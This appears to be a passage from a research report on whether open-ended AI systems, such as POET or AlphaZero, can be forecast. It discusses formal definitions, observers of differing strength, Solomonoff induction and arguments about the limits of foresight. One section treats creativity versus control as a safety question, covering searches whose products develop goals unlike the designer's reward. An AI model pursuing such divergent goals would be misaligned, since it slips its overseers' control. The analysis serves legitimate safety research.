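Here P is a probability and δ is a small number, such as 0.05. Hughes and colleagues describe this condition as weaker than the original, but a system can meet the original and fail this one, because this one compares the actual losses in a single run instead of their averages. A random walk with normally distributed steps, where the artifact is 100 steps ahead, is an example. Seeing one more step lowers the expected squared error from 100 to 99. But that step may have taken the walker away from where it will end up, and the new forecast has about a 48 per cent chance of being worse than the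 old one. After 90 steps, with ten left, the chance that the latest forecast is worse than the original one is still about 19 per cent. The random walk would pass if δ could be larger when the two histories are close in length, and they mention that δ could vary.

They suggest relaxing novelty in the same way, so that the loss only has to be unlikely to fall as artifacts get further away. If the condition still requires only some later artifact, the random walk passes, because an artifact about 160 times as distant has only about a 5 per cent chance of a smaller loss. The heated room fails because its errors all have nearly the same spread at long horizons, so any later artifact has almost an even chance of a smaller loss than an earlier one. This variant therefore excludes systems whose unpredictability grows by ever more negligible amounts.

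The other main alternative uses compression. The observer has a code that turns each artifact into a string of zeros and ones and can improve the code after seeing each new artifact. A system is novel if, whenever the code is frozen, some later artifact needs a longer string. It is learnable if seeing more artifacts always shortens the string for each future artifact. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that this version is equivalent to the original under appropriate conditions.

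Those conditions would have to be quite restrictive. A string contains a whole number of bits, so each additional artifact the observer sees must shorten the string needed for every future artifact by at least one bit. The observer sees 998 artifacts between the first and artifact 1,000, so artifact 1,000 must need at least 998 bits when the observer has seen only the first. More distant artifacts must need still longer strings, without limit, so any learnable system is automatically novel. In the original version, neither learnability nor novelty implies the other.

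None of the three toy processes meets the compression version if the observer uses an efficient code. For instance, encoding the coin-tossing walker's position after 100 steps takes only about five bits, so the code cannot save a bit at every step.

The compression version still does not distinguish discoveries from chance. A system that tosses a coin at each step and publishes the full record of its tosses so far would meet both conditions. An observer who has seen t artifacts knows the first t tosses and needs T − t bits to describe the rest of artifact T. Later artifacts therefore need longer descriptions, and each new artifact the observer sees shortens the description of artifact T by one bit.

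A version of the code that loses some detail is more useful for judging whether errors matter. The observer sets a tolerance, and the reconstructed artifact only has to be accurate to within it. With a tolerance of one degree, the heated room with evenly spread disturbances needs no bits, because "20°C" is close enough to every future reading. The string never gets longer, so the room is not novel. Hughes and colleagues also consider comparing the number of bits needed at every tolerance, but they leave open which form of the comparison would be best.

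### Subtracting the uncertainty that nobody could remove

The random walk and the record of coin tosses both qualify because the formula counts all errors, including those that nobody could have avoided. The natural repair is to subtract the unavoidable part:

excess loss = E[ℓ(t, T)] − E[ℓ*(t, T)]

Here ℓ* is the loss of an ideal predictor that has seen the same artifacts and knows the true probabilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues use a similar difference to compare a model's predictions with a reference that stands for the truth. In all three toy processes the observer already predicts as well as the ideal predictor, so the excess loss is zero at every horizon and the novelty condition fails.

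Hughes and colleagues anticipate this repair. They suggest that subtracting an estimate of the uncertainty due to chance may be useful in practice, and cite a method from *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021). That paper developed the method for curious agents, programs that explore by seeking out whatever they predict badly. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a noisy television because its predictions of the screen never improve. The paper's agent predicts both what it will see next and how large its squared error is likely to be. Its reward for exploring is the actual squared error minus the predicted one.

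In one test, they trained networks to predict the second of two handwritten digits, which was an identical image if the first was a 0 and a random digit from 2 to 9 if the first was a 1. A standard network kept making larger errors after a 1, so a curious agent using it would have kept returning to the random images. With the subtraction, both kinds of pair became equally rewarding. In a simulated set of rooms containing a noisy television, only the agent with the subtraction explored much of the space.

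The method keeps agents away from noise, but its estimate is not the same as an ideal predictor's error. The network learns to estimate the size of its errors from the errors it makes, and the best estimate is the average squared error in a given situation, whatever the cause. If the network fails to learn a pattern, its estimate will come to include the resulting errors as if they were noise. In the novelty condition, this kind of subtraction would measure how far the errors exceed what the observer expected, so an observer who always expected very large errors would never find anything novel.

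The proper fix therefore needs the ideal predictor, and we have to decide what it is allowed to know. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the result as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it with better than even odds. Whether the uncertainty is due to chance or to ignorance depends on the model we use to analyse the toss.

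How predictable something is depends on the observer's computing power as well as their information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into structure and randomness for an observer with a fixed amount of computation. For example, computers usually produce "random" numbers by running a definite calculation from a starting number. The results look random to an observer who cannot reverse the calculation, but they are predictable in principle.

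There may still be uncertainty that no observer could remove. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of radioactive decay, where the randomness comes from physical law and not from the choice of model. If decaying atoms determined the walker's steps, the ideal predictor could do no better at predicting them than the ordinary observer. But this would apply only to systems that get their randomness from such a source.

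Even when the facts are fixed, "uncertainty that nobody could remove" can mean uncertainty that no amount of data from a particular source would remove, or uncertainty that no data from any source would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example with a hidden bit, either 0 or 1. All of the observer's data come from one place, where the results are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden bit. The observer has to predict the result at another place, where the result always equals the hidden bit. No amount of data from the first place helps, but a single observation at the second removes all the uncertainty. Young concludes that we can call uncertainty reducible only relative to some way of gathering data.

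The observer in the DeepMind definition can gather data only by watching the artifacts. Suppose that reading the system's code would reveal some fact about it that watching never could. Uncertainty about this fact will count towards novelty if we subtract only the uncertainty that no investigation could remove, but not if we subtract all the uncertainty that watching cannot remove.

The repair can also cause problems for the learnability condition. Young proves that, in a class of cases where the available data cannot reveal a hidden fact, more data never narrows the gap between the observer and someone who knows the fact, and can widen it because the informed person makes better use of the same data. If we used the excess loss in both conditions, a system could therefore stop being learnable while the observer's forecasts were improving.

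ROTATE, the program that trains an agent to cooperate with strangers, shows how hard it is to find an ideal predictor in practice. Its loss, regret, measures how far the agent falls short of an ideal teammate. Wang and colleagues don't know how well that teammate would do, so they train another program to stand in for it. To check this stand-in, they independently trained replacement stand-ins for five partners in a cooking game. The average scores differed by less than one point, but the scores with individual partners differed much more. With one partner the original stand-in scored 113.4 and the replacement 136.8, while with another they scored 178.4 and 149.3. In one version of the game the estimated regret stayed negative after the eighth round, although true regret can't be negative because nobody can outperform the ideal teammate. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent's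 growing skill and partly to too little training for the stand-in.

Whether a system is open-ended can depend on the choice of ideal predictor. Suppose a computer's random-number generator determines the steps of the random walk. If the ideal predictor has only the walker's positions and cannot reverse the generator's calculation, the observer's excess loss is zero and the walk is not novel. If the ideal predictor also has the generator's starting number, it can calculate every future step, so its loss is zero and the same observer's excess loss grows for as long as the walk continues.

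## The view that novelty is relative, so a stronger observer could forecast it

On the relative view of novelty, "open-ended" is relative to an observer, just as "to the left of" is relative to a viewpoint, even when the speaker mentions neither. A lamp can be to the left of a sofa for someone at the door and to its right for someone at the window, without the two disagreeing about where the furniture is.

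Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same system and use the same loss. The three-line argument shows at most that if the system is open-ended for Ann, it is not predictable to her. It implies nothing about Ben, so the system can be open-ended for Ann and predictable to Ben without contradiction.

The relative view can be consistent even if no system fits it, so supporting it also requires examples of systems that are open-ended for one observer and predictable to another.

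### Go players, aircraft and Wikipedia

One example from Hughes and colleagues is AlphaZero, which learns Go by playing against itself. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or ways of playing, that it learns in training. They imagine an oracle that knows the Nash strategy for Go, which no opponent can exploit. The oracle plays this strategy against each policy and predicts how often the policy will win. According to Hughes and colleagues, the oracle never finds a policy novel, so AlphaZero is not open-ended to that observer.

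An oracle that knows perfect play in Go can predict the results of some games with certainty. The usual scoring rules out draws, so one side can force a win, and the oracle beats every policy when it plays that side. But knowing perfect play does not reveal which moves a half-trained policy will choose. If the loss measured errors in predicting moves instead of results, the policy's blunders might surprise the oracle as much as any other observer.

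AlphaZero's policies become novel to an average human player earlier in training than to an expert. At some point they also stop being learnable for the average player, because their style is too unusual for that player to work out how to play better from it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that systems remain open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers.

A system is therefore open-ended only to observers in a middle range of ability, who can learn from what it produces and still find it new. In the aircraft example, the engineering student is in this range, while the mouse cannot learn from the designs and the superintelligent alien finds nothing new in them.

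A system can also stop being open-ended for the same observer, by losing either learnability or novelty. Hughes and colleagues describe someone who reads increasingly complex articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reading is open-ended for this person until their memory is full. After that, they forget old articles as they read new ones, and learnability fails because someone who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will find the article on the chain rule harder. If they read only about elliptic curve cryptography, they may instead come to understand every article, and then novelty fails.

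A similar band appears in research on creativity. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) defines creativity by its effect on an observer and rewards a program for making things that another program, the appraiser, can learn. The reward is the appraiser's loss before learning minus its loss afterwards. Something familiar gets little reward because the loss starts low, and pure noise gets little because the loss stays high. The paper compares this with the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's 1960 theory that people take most pleasure in things of intermediate novelty.

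The limits of the band are less clear-cut in the DeepMind formula. An alien who predicted every design perfectly would fail the learnability condition as well as the novelty condition, because a loss of zero cannot fall further. A weak observer can also fail the novelty condition, like the person who always guesses 20°C for the heated room and is equally wrong at every horizon.

### A walk with a hidden list

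An example invented for this report shows that a system can be open-ended for one observer and perfectly predictable to another. Before a walk begins, someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and records the results as a list of +1s and −1s. The walker then takes its steps from the list. Ann knows the procedure but has never seen the list, while Ben has a copy. Each observer's loss is the squared error in predicting the walker's position.

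For Ann this is the plain random walk, so her expected squared error equals the horizon and both conditions hold. Ben adds up the next entries on his list, so his error is zero at every horizon. The walk is therefore open-ended for Ann but predictable for Ben, although they see the same artifacts and use the same loss.

The expected losses here are averages over many copies of the walk, each with its own list of coin tosses. If all the copies shared one list, Ann's loss would be her actual error on a single path. That error can rise as well as fall when she sees another step, so the strict learnability condition would fail. Whether the walk is open-ended for Ann therefore also depends on which facts we hold fixed when we take the average.

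Between Ann and Ben there are observers with imperfect copies of the list. If each entry is independently correct with probability q, the best possible forecast has this expected squared error:

E[ℓ(t, T)] = 4q(1 − q) × (T − t)

| Horizon | No list | List 90% correct | List 99.9% correct | Exact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 3,600 | 40 | 0 |

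The walk is open-ended for everyone except someone who has the exact list. An observer whose list is 99.9 per cent correct has only 1/250 of Ann's expected squared error, but that error still grows with the horizon and falls as the observer sees more steps. A system is therefore either open-ended for an observer or not, even though observers differ in strength by degrees. Someone who wants to know where the walker will be in 10,000 steps will care much less about whether the walk is open-ended than about the size of the error, which is typically about 6 paces with the good list and 100 without one.

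The example also depends on the list existing before the walk. If radioactive decay determined each step as the walker took it, nobody could predict the steps better than Ann. So even if novelty is relative, some systems may have no stronger observer.

### Replacing the list with a key

Ben's list has to be as long as the walk, but a pseudorandom generator can replace it with a short key. In cryptography, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains, this is a function that stretches a short random key into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Equivalently, no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Jax, a software library for machine learning, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2,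 3 and so on with a key.

Such generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

Suppose the walker's steps come from a generator with a 256-bit key. Ann has an ordinary computer and no key, so her expected squared error still almost exactly equals the horizon. If she could do noticeably better, she could use her forecasts to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. Ben can calculate every step because he has the key.

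A third observer, Cleo, has no key but can do unlimited computation. After watching 300 steps, she tries all 2²⁵⁶ keys and discards those that don't reproduce what she saw. The right key is almost certainly the only one left, and from then on she predicts as well as Ben.

A generator with finite memory must eventually repeat itself, so this walk is open-ended for Ann only up to a time limit. That limit can be far longer than anyone could watch.

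### Three ways of being stronger

Ben is a stronger observer than Ann because he has more information, and Cleo is stronger than Ann because she can do more computation. Information and computation can sometimes replace each other, as they do here, but Cleo's computer would not help her predict the coin-tossed list, because every possible continuation fits the steps so far equally well.

An observer can also be stronger because it starts with a better model. Suppose the key has only 20 bits, and two people with identical laptops watch the same first 40 steps. One assumes the steps are coin tosses and never looks for a pattern. The other suspects that this generator produced them, tries all 1,048,576 keys in a moment, and almost certainly finds the right one.

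The starting model also affects how people interpret extra information. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Fred walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3 and expects the next to be 4. Scott, who has already seen that the next house is 5, is more inclined to think that the street uses prime numbers. But he may still find it more plausible that the numbering is normal and 4 is missing, because streets numbered with primes are so unusual.

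Observers can be stronger in different ways, so they cannot always be put in a single ranking. Suppose one person has only the odd-numbered entries of the hidden list and another has only the even-numbered ones. Each can perfectly predict the steps that the other can only guess, so neither has a lower loss on every artifact. If they combined their entries, they could predict the whole walk.

Go provides a less artificial example. Hughes and colleagues mention that researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. An amateur who knows such a strategy may correctly forecast that the program will lose a game that a much better player would expect it to win. Calling one observer stronger than another is therefore incomplete unless we specify which artifacts and horizons the comparison covers.

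### Predictability relative to an observer's instruments

Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2018) define predictability partly in terms of the observer's information in *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics*. They consider a repeatable experiment that gives the result 0 or 1. The full state of the world at each trial may contain endless detail, but the observer learns about it only through an "extractor", a physical instrument that returns a finite string of bits without disturbing the experiment. An algorithm then uses those bits to output 0, 1 or "prediction withheld".

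The algorithm is correct if it never makes a wrong prediction and, with enough repetitions of the experiment, makes any required number of right ones. An experiment is predictable for a set of extractors if some algorithm is correct when combined with an extractor from the set. Requiring repeated success rules out lucky guesses. Disturbing the experiment is not allowed, which excludes systems that react to forecasts.

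For example, someone who knows a cannonball's speed can measure the position of the cannon's muzzle with a ruler, calculate the firing angle, and predict roughly where the ball will land. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the precision of the ruler.

The definition also clarifies what it means to call chaotic systems unpredictable. Abbott and colleagues use a simple chaotic system that starts with an endless string of bits and deletes the first bit at each step. The result after k steps is the bit then at the front. An instrument that can read the first k + 1 bits of the original string predicts this result with certainty, while one that can read only the first k bits cannot. Each extra bit of precision allows prediction one step further ahead. They argue that the unpredictability of chaos over any finite time is relative in this way and comes from our limits on measurement.

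If we allow every possible extractor, we get an absolute notion of predictability, which Abbott, Calude and Svozil had already defined in *On the Unpredictability of Individual Quantum Measurement Outcomes* (2014). They prove that the results of certain quantum measurements are unpredictable in this sense. The proof relies on three assumptions, one of which is that quantum mechanics makes correct predictions. Sheth and colleagues would need this absolute unpredictability to support their phrase "intrinsically unpredictable".

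A walk can be novel to an observer even if its steps are predictable to them in this sense, because this kind of predictability concerns certainty and lets the observer withhold predictions. Suppose someone has every tenth entry of the hidden list. If they predict only those steps, they are never wrong and can make as many correct predictions as anyone requires, so the steps count as predictable for them. But the walk also meets the novelty condition for them, because the other nine tenths of the steps add up to an ever larger error in position.

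### Randomness and structure for a limited computer

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes a similar allowance for computation. Its measures start with all the programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset X within a given time limit. From these we choose the program P* that gives the smallest value of:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length and the other term is its expected loss, both in bits. The length of the chosen program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can find. The chosen program's expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random to that observer.

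Random noise has high time-bounded entropy but hardly any epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A strictly alternating string of 0s and 1s has little of either. Encrypted text looks like noise to an observer without the key. Computer code and pictures of animals contain a lot of structure.

The paper proves that the output of a pseudorandom generator looks like noise to any observer limited to efficient programs. If a generator turns a 256-bit key into a million bits, its output has a time-bounded entropy of almost a million bits and very little epiplexity. For an observer with unlimited computation, the output contains only 256 bits of randomness, because the key determines everything else. So the amount of randomness in the same data differs by nearly a million bits between Ann and Cleo.

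Allowing more computation never increases the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. For ordinary data, it typically raises epiplexity and lowers time-bounded entropy, as a stronger computer finds patterns in what had looked random.

The walks show that a system can be open-ended for one observer and predictable to another. But although the pseudorandom walk is open-ended for Ann, its steps have almost no epiplexity for her, and nobody would call the walker inventive. Scientific discoveries and new designs contain structure as well as apparent chance, so the walks do not show that these become predictable in the same way.

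### Whether all reasonable observers would agree

Even if open-endedness is relative to an observer, experiments can settle whether a system is open-ended for any one observer. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the choice of observer may matter less than it seems, because "reasonable" observers may be those whose predictions eventually approximate Solomonoff induction. Such observers would eventually agree about which systems are open-ended.

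Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960. In effect, it starts with every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates it with a general-purpose computer that runs random programs, with a coin toss choosing each bit. Let M(x) be the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x. Short programs are more likely to occur by chance, so the strings they produce get more weight. After seeing x, the observer gives a continuation y the probability M(xy)/M(x).

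Suppose such an observer watches a deterministic system that a computer could simulate. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints all the system's artifacts as one long string of bits. The coin tosses produce that program with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so the observer assigns the true history at least that probability, however long it becomes.

Now freeze the observer's model after t artifacts and ask about a later artifact T. The observer gives the entire true continuation up to T a probability of M(first T artifacts)/M(first t artifacts). Artifact T alone must be at least as probable as that whole continuation. The loss, measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, is therefore limited:

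ℓ(t, T) ≤ log₂ [M(first t artifacts) / M(first T artifacts)] ≤ K

The last step holds because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator at least 2⁻ᴷ. So no later artifact, however distant, can cost the observer more than about K bits. (The figure is approximate because the length of the shortest program depends slightly on the choice of computer.)

The observer's loss also tends to zero at all horizons at once as the history gets longer. The history's probability M can only fall as observations are added, but it never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, so it must level off at some positive value. Once M is close to that value, the fraction in the formula is close to 1 for every later T, and its logarithm is close to zero.

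A matching result holds for predictions one step ahead. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) shows that the losses over an infinite run total at most about K bits. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the observer will therefore give the true next bit less than even odds at most about 1,000 times, even if the program runs forever. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a form of the bound in which the probabilities of error add up to at most K ln 2 plus a constant.

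Most of that loss can come early. Chernov and colleagues give the example of a system that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture. A full-colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels can contain about 6.3 million bits, so the bound on the total loss is huge. But after the first showing, the loss on all later showings combined is at most a small constant.

### What the bound implies

A stronger observer could forecast the output of any single deterministic program by running a copy of it ahead of the original. Solomonoff induction describes one observer that learns to predict all such programs without knowing in advance which one is running.

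This makes Hughes and colleagues' suggestion about reasonable observers awkward. POET, the program that invents obstacle courses, is deterministic and computable if its random numbers come from a generator with a fixed key and nothing outside interferes. A Solomonoff observer's loss on its courses would therefore be bounded and eventually fall almost to zero. Yet Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for human observers for a while, so humans either disagree with the reasonable observers or are not yet among them.

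The ceiling doesn't quite prove that the novelty condition fails, because a loss can keep rising towards a ceiling without reaching it, as in the heated room. But any such growth would soon be too small to matter. Zhu and Van Roy's definition of open-ended learning excludes this kind of case more clearly, because it requires that continued improvement depend on acquiring useful information at a rate that does not fade to zero. A Solomonoff observer needs at most about K bits to learn everything about a deterministic program, so the average information gained per artifact must fade to zero.

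For systems that contain real chance, however, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* explains that the predictor's probabilities converge on the true probabilities. The observer learns that a coin is fair but not how it will land. For a random walk with true coin tosses, the loss on the walker's position still grows without limit, by about one bit each time the horizon quadruples, and the novelty condition holds. An aimless walk would therefore remain novel to reasonable observers forever, while a deterministic program that kept proving deeper theorems would eventually hardly surprise them. This is close to the opposite of what researchers want from a definition of open-endedness.

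Many real systems mix regular and arbitrary parts, such as an AI agent that receives messages from people. If the messages never settle into a computable pattern, the bound gives no useful limit for the whole system, but the observer can still learn the regular part. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider strings in which a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits, for example by making every second bit repeat the one before it. The probability of error on the fixed bits still tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker, however, because for some patterns these probabilities have an infinite sum and only their squares have a finite one. The proven bound on the sum of squares grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern.

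The bound also sets no time by which the surprises must end. A very short program can print zeros for a very long time and then print something else, so even a Solomonoff observer may be surprised after a billion uneventful steps. Chernov and colleagues point out that the method is too general for anything useful to be said about its accuracy at any particular moment.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction, because M is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate it exactly. A program can produce estimates that rise towards the true value, but it cannot calculate how close they are. No computable observer could match Solomonoff induction on every deterministic system, because someone could always write a program that calculates the observer's forecast and does the opposite.

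Computable approximations exist, and Hughes and colleagues require only that reasonable observers approximate the ideal. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that relying on approximations gives up the agreement between observers that Hughes and colleagues hoped for. Which strings count as simple depends on the computer or programming language. In most languages, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then only ones, but a language could be designed in which it is longer. Two Solomonoff observers who use different languages may therefore make opposite forecasts after seeing ten zeros.

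Defenders of the method answer that such observers come to agree as they see more data. Neth accepts this for the ideal, uncomputable predictors but points out that their computable approximations do not always converge. Every observer that anyone could build is computable, so two observers that approximate Solomonoff induction could watch the same system indefinitely and still disagree about whether it is open-ended.

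## The view that no available observer could forecast it

Solomonoff's ideal predictor could learn to forecast any deterministic program, but nobody can build it. The pessimistic position starts from this gap between conceivable observers and available ones. Pessimists can accept that novelty is relative to the observer and that "predictable open-endedness" is not a contradiction. They claim only that, for the systems that matter, nobody has or can get an observer strong enough to forecast the artifacts.

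On this view, the conflict between creativity and predictability is real, and the claim would be false for any system that even one available observer could forecast. A forecaster might be unavailable because forecasting would take too much computation or because some principle rules it out. Better computers could remove only the first obstacle.

### Creativity and control as a research question

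Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, treat the tension between creativity and control as a question for experiments. They discuss "open-ended search", which includes programs like POET and artificial worlds like Tierra.

The designer of such a search has only indirect influence over what it produces, and Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy. A program meant to recognise photographs can be rewarded for doing so, but someone who wants to create intelligence might instead reward simulated creatures for surviving and hope that intelligence emerges. The creatures may then develop goals that match neither the designer's wish nor the reward. Evolution set a precedent when it favoured reproduction but produced humans, who use birth control.

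They suggest that the products of open-ended searches may be too far removed from the starting conditions for anyone to foresee, because these searches often involve chaos, populations that evolve in response to one another, and chance events with lasting effects. But they also suggest that there may be higher-level regularities that form "predictable and exploitable attractors". An attractor is a state that a process approaches from many starting points, as the heated room approaches 20°C. If such regularities exist, someone could predict a general feature of the artifacts without predicting any particular one.

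The evidence from living things is mixed. People can steer a trait by selecting for it in every generation, as breeders did when they made foxes tame within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads did great ecological damage in Australia without solving the problem they were released to solve. These two cases show that people failed to foresee side effects, but not that a better-informed observer would have failed too.

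Ecoffet and colleagues therefore offer few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. In one, researchers would train a controller to take an exact goal and choose the incentives for an open-ended search. If the controller reliably steered the search to the goals it was given, at least the features those goals specified would be predictable.

### Stanley on the limits of foresight

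Kenneth Stanley, who helped develop POET and novelty search, is more certain that foresight has limits. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Stanley argued that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would foresee future inventions little better than we do. He reasoned that each invention depends on stepping stones whose importance nobody could have recognised beforehand.

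Stanley and Shapira discussed someone who sets out to build a computer in 1844, a century before the early electronic computer ENIAC. Stanley thought this person would fail, because the vacuum tubes that ENIAC needed came from curiosity-driven research that had nothing to do with computers. He argued that a superintelligence would form better hypotheses but would still have to test them in the world. Shapira replied that the failure would reflect only the limits of human intelligence, and that a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped vacuum tubes and built a modern computer on the first attempt.

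Stanley is right that thought alone can't supply every fact. Two hypotheses can fit everything observed so far and still predict different results for the next experiment, so someone has to run it. But this doesn't show that every historical step was necessary, or that a cleverer researcher would need nearly as many experiments. The thought experiment can't establish how many would be needed, because nobody can rerun nineteenth-century research with a superintelligence to find out.

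The argument also applies only to inventions beyond what the observer already knows. An electrical engineer from 1950 could forecast much of what inventors did after 1844, because they would know which stepping stones led to later inventions. Stanley allows that people can anticipate an invention once they are very close to it. So even if Stanley is right, the argument limits how far ahead an observer can forecast, and short-range forecasts may still be possible.

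### Whether predicting an invention is making it

Another argument for pessimism is that nobody can predict an invention in detail before someone has thought of it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who credited the argument to Karl Popper, illustrated it in 1981 with a story set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents the wheel.

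We can make this more exact with the DeepMind definition. Suppose the artifacts are complete designs and the loss is cross-entropy. An observer whose loss on a design is b bits gave it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so the design will appear about once in every 2ᵇ random samples from the observer's model. If the loss is 20 bits, that is about once in a million samples, and anyone who could recognise a good design could generate a few million and probably find the invention before the system produced it. If the loss is 1,000 bits, the design will appear about once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ samples, which is too rare for sampling to be a practical way to find it.

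A stronger observer that forecasts a design in detail therefore only moves the invention earlier. The forecast can still be useful. If a forecaster describes a dangerous molecule that a system is going to make, people have a description and some time, which is much better than having the molecule and no time. (The description could also leak and help someone else to make it.)

More importantly, people often don't need a forecast to include the design. A forecast that the next aircraft will have two engines doesn't include the aircraft's design, and the argument about the wheel gives no reason to think such forecasts are impossible.

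The argument does show that to forecast an artifact in detail, a forecaster must already know, or be able to work out, everything in it that the forecast describes. If a system makes discoveries that no human could make, no unaided human could forecast them in detail. Another machine might be able to, but its forecasts would be as new to people as the discoveries.

Hughes and colleagues appeal to a related idea, the "inherent unpredictability of knowledge creation", citing the physicist David Deutsch. They suggest that some safety problems may be unavoidable but that people may be able to solve them as they arise, so they recommend building systems that become safer by adapting to their failures. This makes sense for failures that people can survive and correct, but it doesn't replace forecasting the failures that they can't.

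### Processes without a shortcut

Running a process may also be the only way to find out what it will do. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid turns on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. Yet no general method can determine from the starting pattern whether the grid will ever show certain kinds of behaviour. Mark Bedau, who devised the early statistical test for open-ended evolution, calls a large-scale pattern "weakly emergent" if the small-scale rules determine it but we can derive it from them only by simulation. He imagines a supercalculator, like the one in Laplace's thought experiment, who knows every law and initial condition. She would be much faster than us, but she "would still need to simulate".

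Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, quote this remark and argue that whether it holds depends on what the observer knows. When two observers both lack the time to simulate a process, one might still work out the result if its background knowledge happened to include the missing information. Similarly, someone with the answer to a hard puzzle can check it quickly, even if finding it would have taken years. The argument is logically correct, but for a new process the most likely source of the missing information is someone who has already run it.

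There is a simpler reply, which is that running the process can itself be a way of forecasting it. Imagine an exact copy of the system that starts at the same moment and runs k times as fast. The artifact that the original will produce at time T appears in the copy at time T/k, so the observer gets this much notice:

notice = T × (1 − 1/k)

A copy of the system that runs twice as fast gives 50 days' notice of an artifact due in 100 days. A copy that runs only 10 per cent faster gives about nine days' notice. The notice is longer for artifacts due later, whereas most forecasts get worse further ahead.

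If the original already runs on the fastest computers available, its owners can run a copy in isolation first and start the original later. The copy's output counts as a forecast, even though the copy has already done the inventing, because the definition depends only on how wrong the prediction is, and an exact copy makes no errors. The copy needs as much computation as the original, which may be a serious practical obstacle, but the method is still possible in principle.

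The reply fails if the copies diverge. If a program gets its random numbers from a generator with a fixed key, a copy with the same key will match it exactly. Without the key, or if the randomness is real, a copy can give a worse forecast than a simple guess. Suppose a copy of the coin-tossing walker starts from the same position but makes its own tosses. After h steps, the expected squared distance between copy and original is 2h. Forecasting that the walker will end up where it started gives an expected squared error of only h.

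In other processes, such differences stay small. Two copies of the heated room with different random disturbances will typically be about 0.14 degrees apart, however long they run. Ecoffet and colleagues hope for this kind of regularity and propose a way to look for it. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a fixed period, split it into several copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies drift apart. If every copy eventually produced the same kind of artifact, an observer could forecast that kind without knowing the random numbers.

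The proposal resembles the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of "replaying life's tape". Gould thought human-level intelligence would probably not evolve again. Ecoffet and colleagues consider the biological evidence too mixed to support a firm conclusion. They also note that early studies of chance in evolutionary programs did not cover recent open-ended algorithms.

Outside input is harder for a copy to reproduce than random numbers. POET runs entirely inside a computer, so a copy of it needs no outside input. An AI agent that answers messages and reads the web would need a copy of its correspondents too. An isolated copy would miss the messages that will shape what the original does, and a copy that went online to receive them would be a second agent acting in the world rather than a forecast.

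### Systems that react to forecasts

A forecast can also fail because the system responds to it. For example, a system might produce one bit at a time, either 0 or 1, after an observer announces a forecast of that bit. If the system always outputs the other bit, every announced forecast is wrong, however powerful the observer is.

An observer who announces probabilities does only slightly better. Suppose the system outputs whichever bit the observer called less likely, and 0 if the observer called them equally likely. The cross-entropy loss of the announcement is then never less than 1 bit, so the observer's best policy is to announce even odds every time. But an observer who does this can secretly write down 0 and always be right. The bit is therefore predictable, though the observer can't announce it correctly. The system also isn't open-ended for this observer, because the loss is 1 bit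 on every artifact and never reaches a new high.

The DeepMind definition excludes such cases because Hughes and colleagues require an observer who cannot intervene on the system, and an announcement that changes the next artifact is an intervention.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that keeping a forecast secret would not stop a person from defying it. He imagined someone whose main aim is to avoid prediction, and who has all the information and reasoning ability that the forecaster has. This person can work out the forecast and then do something else. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if earlier causes fully determine them.

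David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both people could finish their calculations. Suppose each has to simulate the other's entire calculation and then do ten more steps. If the avoider calculates for 1,000 steps, the forecaster needs 1,010, but then the avoider needs 1,020. For every avoider there is some forecaster with enough time, and for every forecaster there is some avoider with enough time. Scriven's argument requires a pair in which both have enough time, but it doesn't follow that such a pair exists, and in this example it can't.

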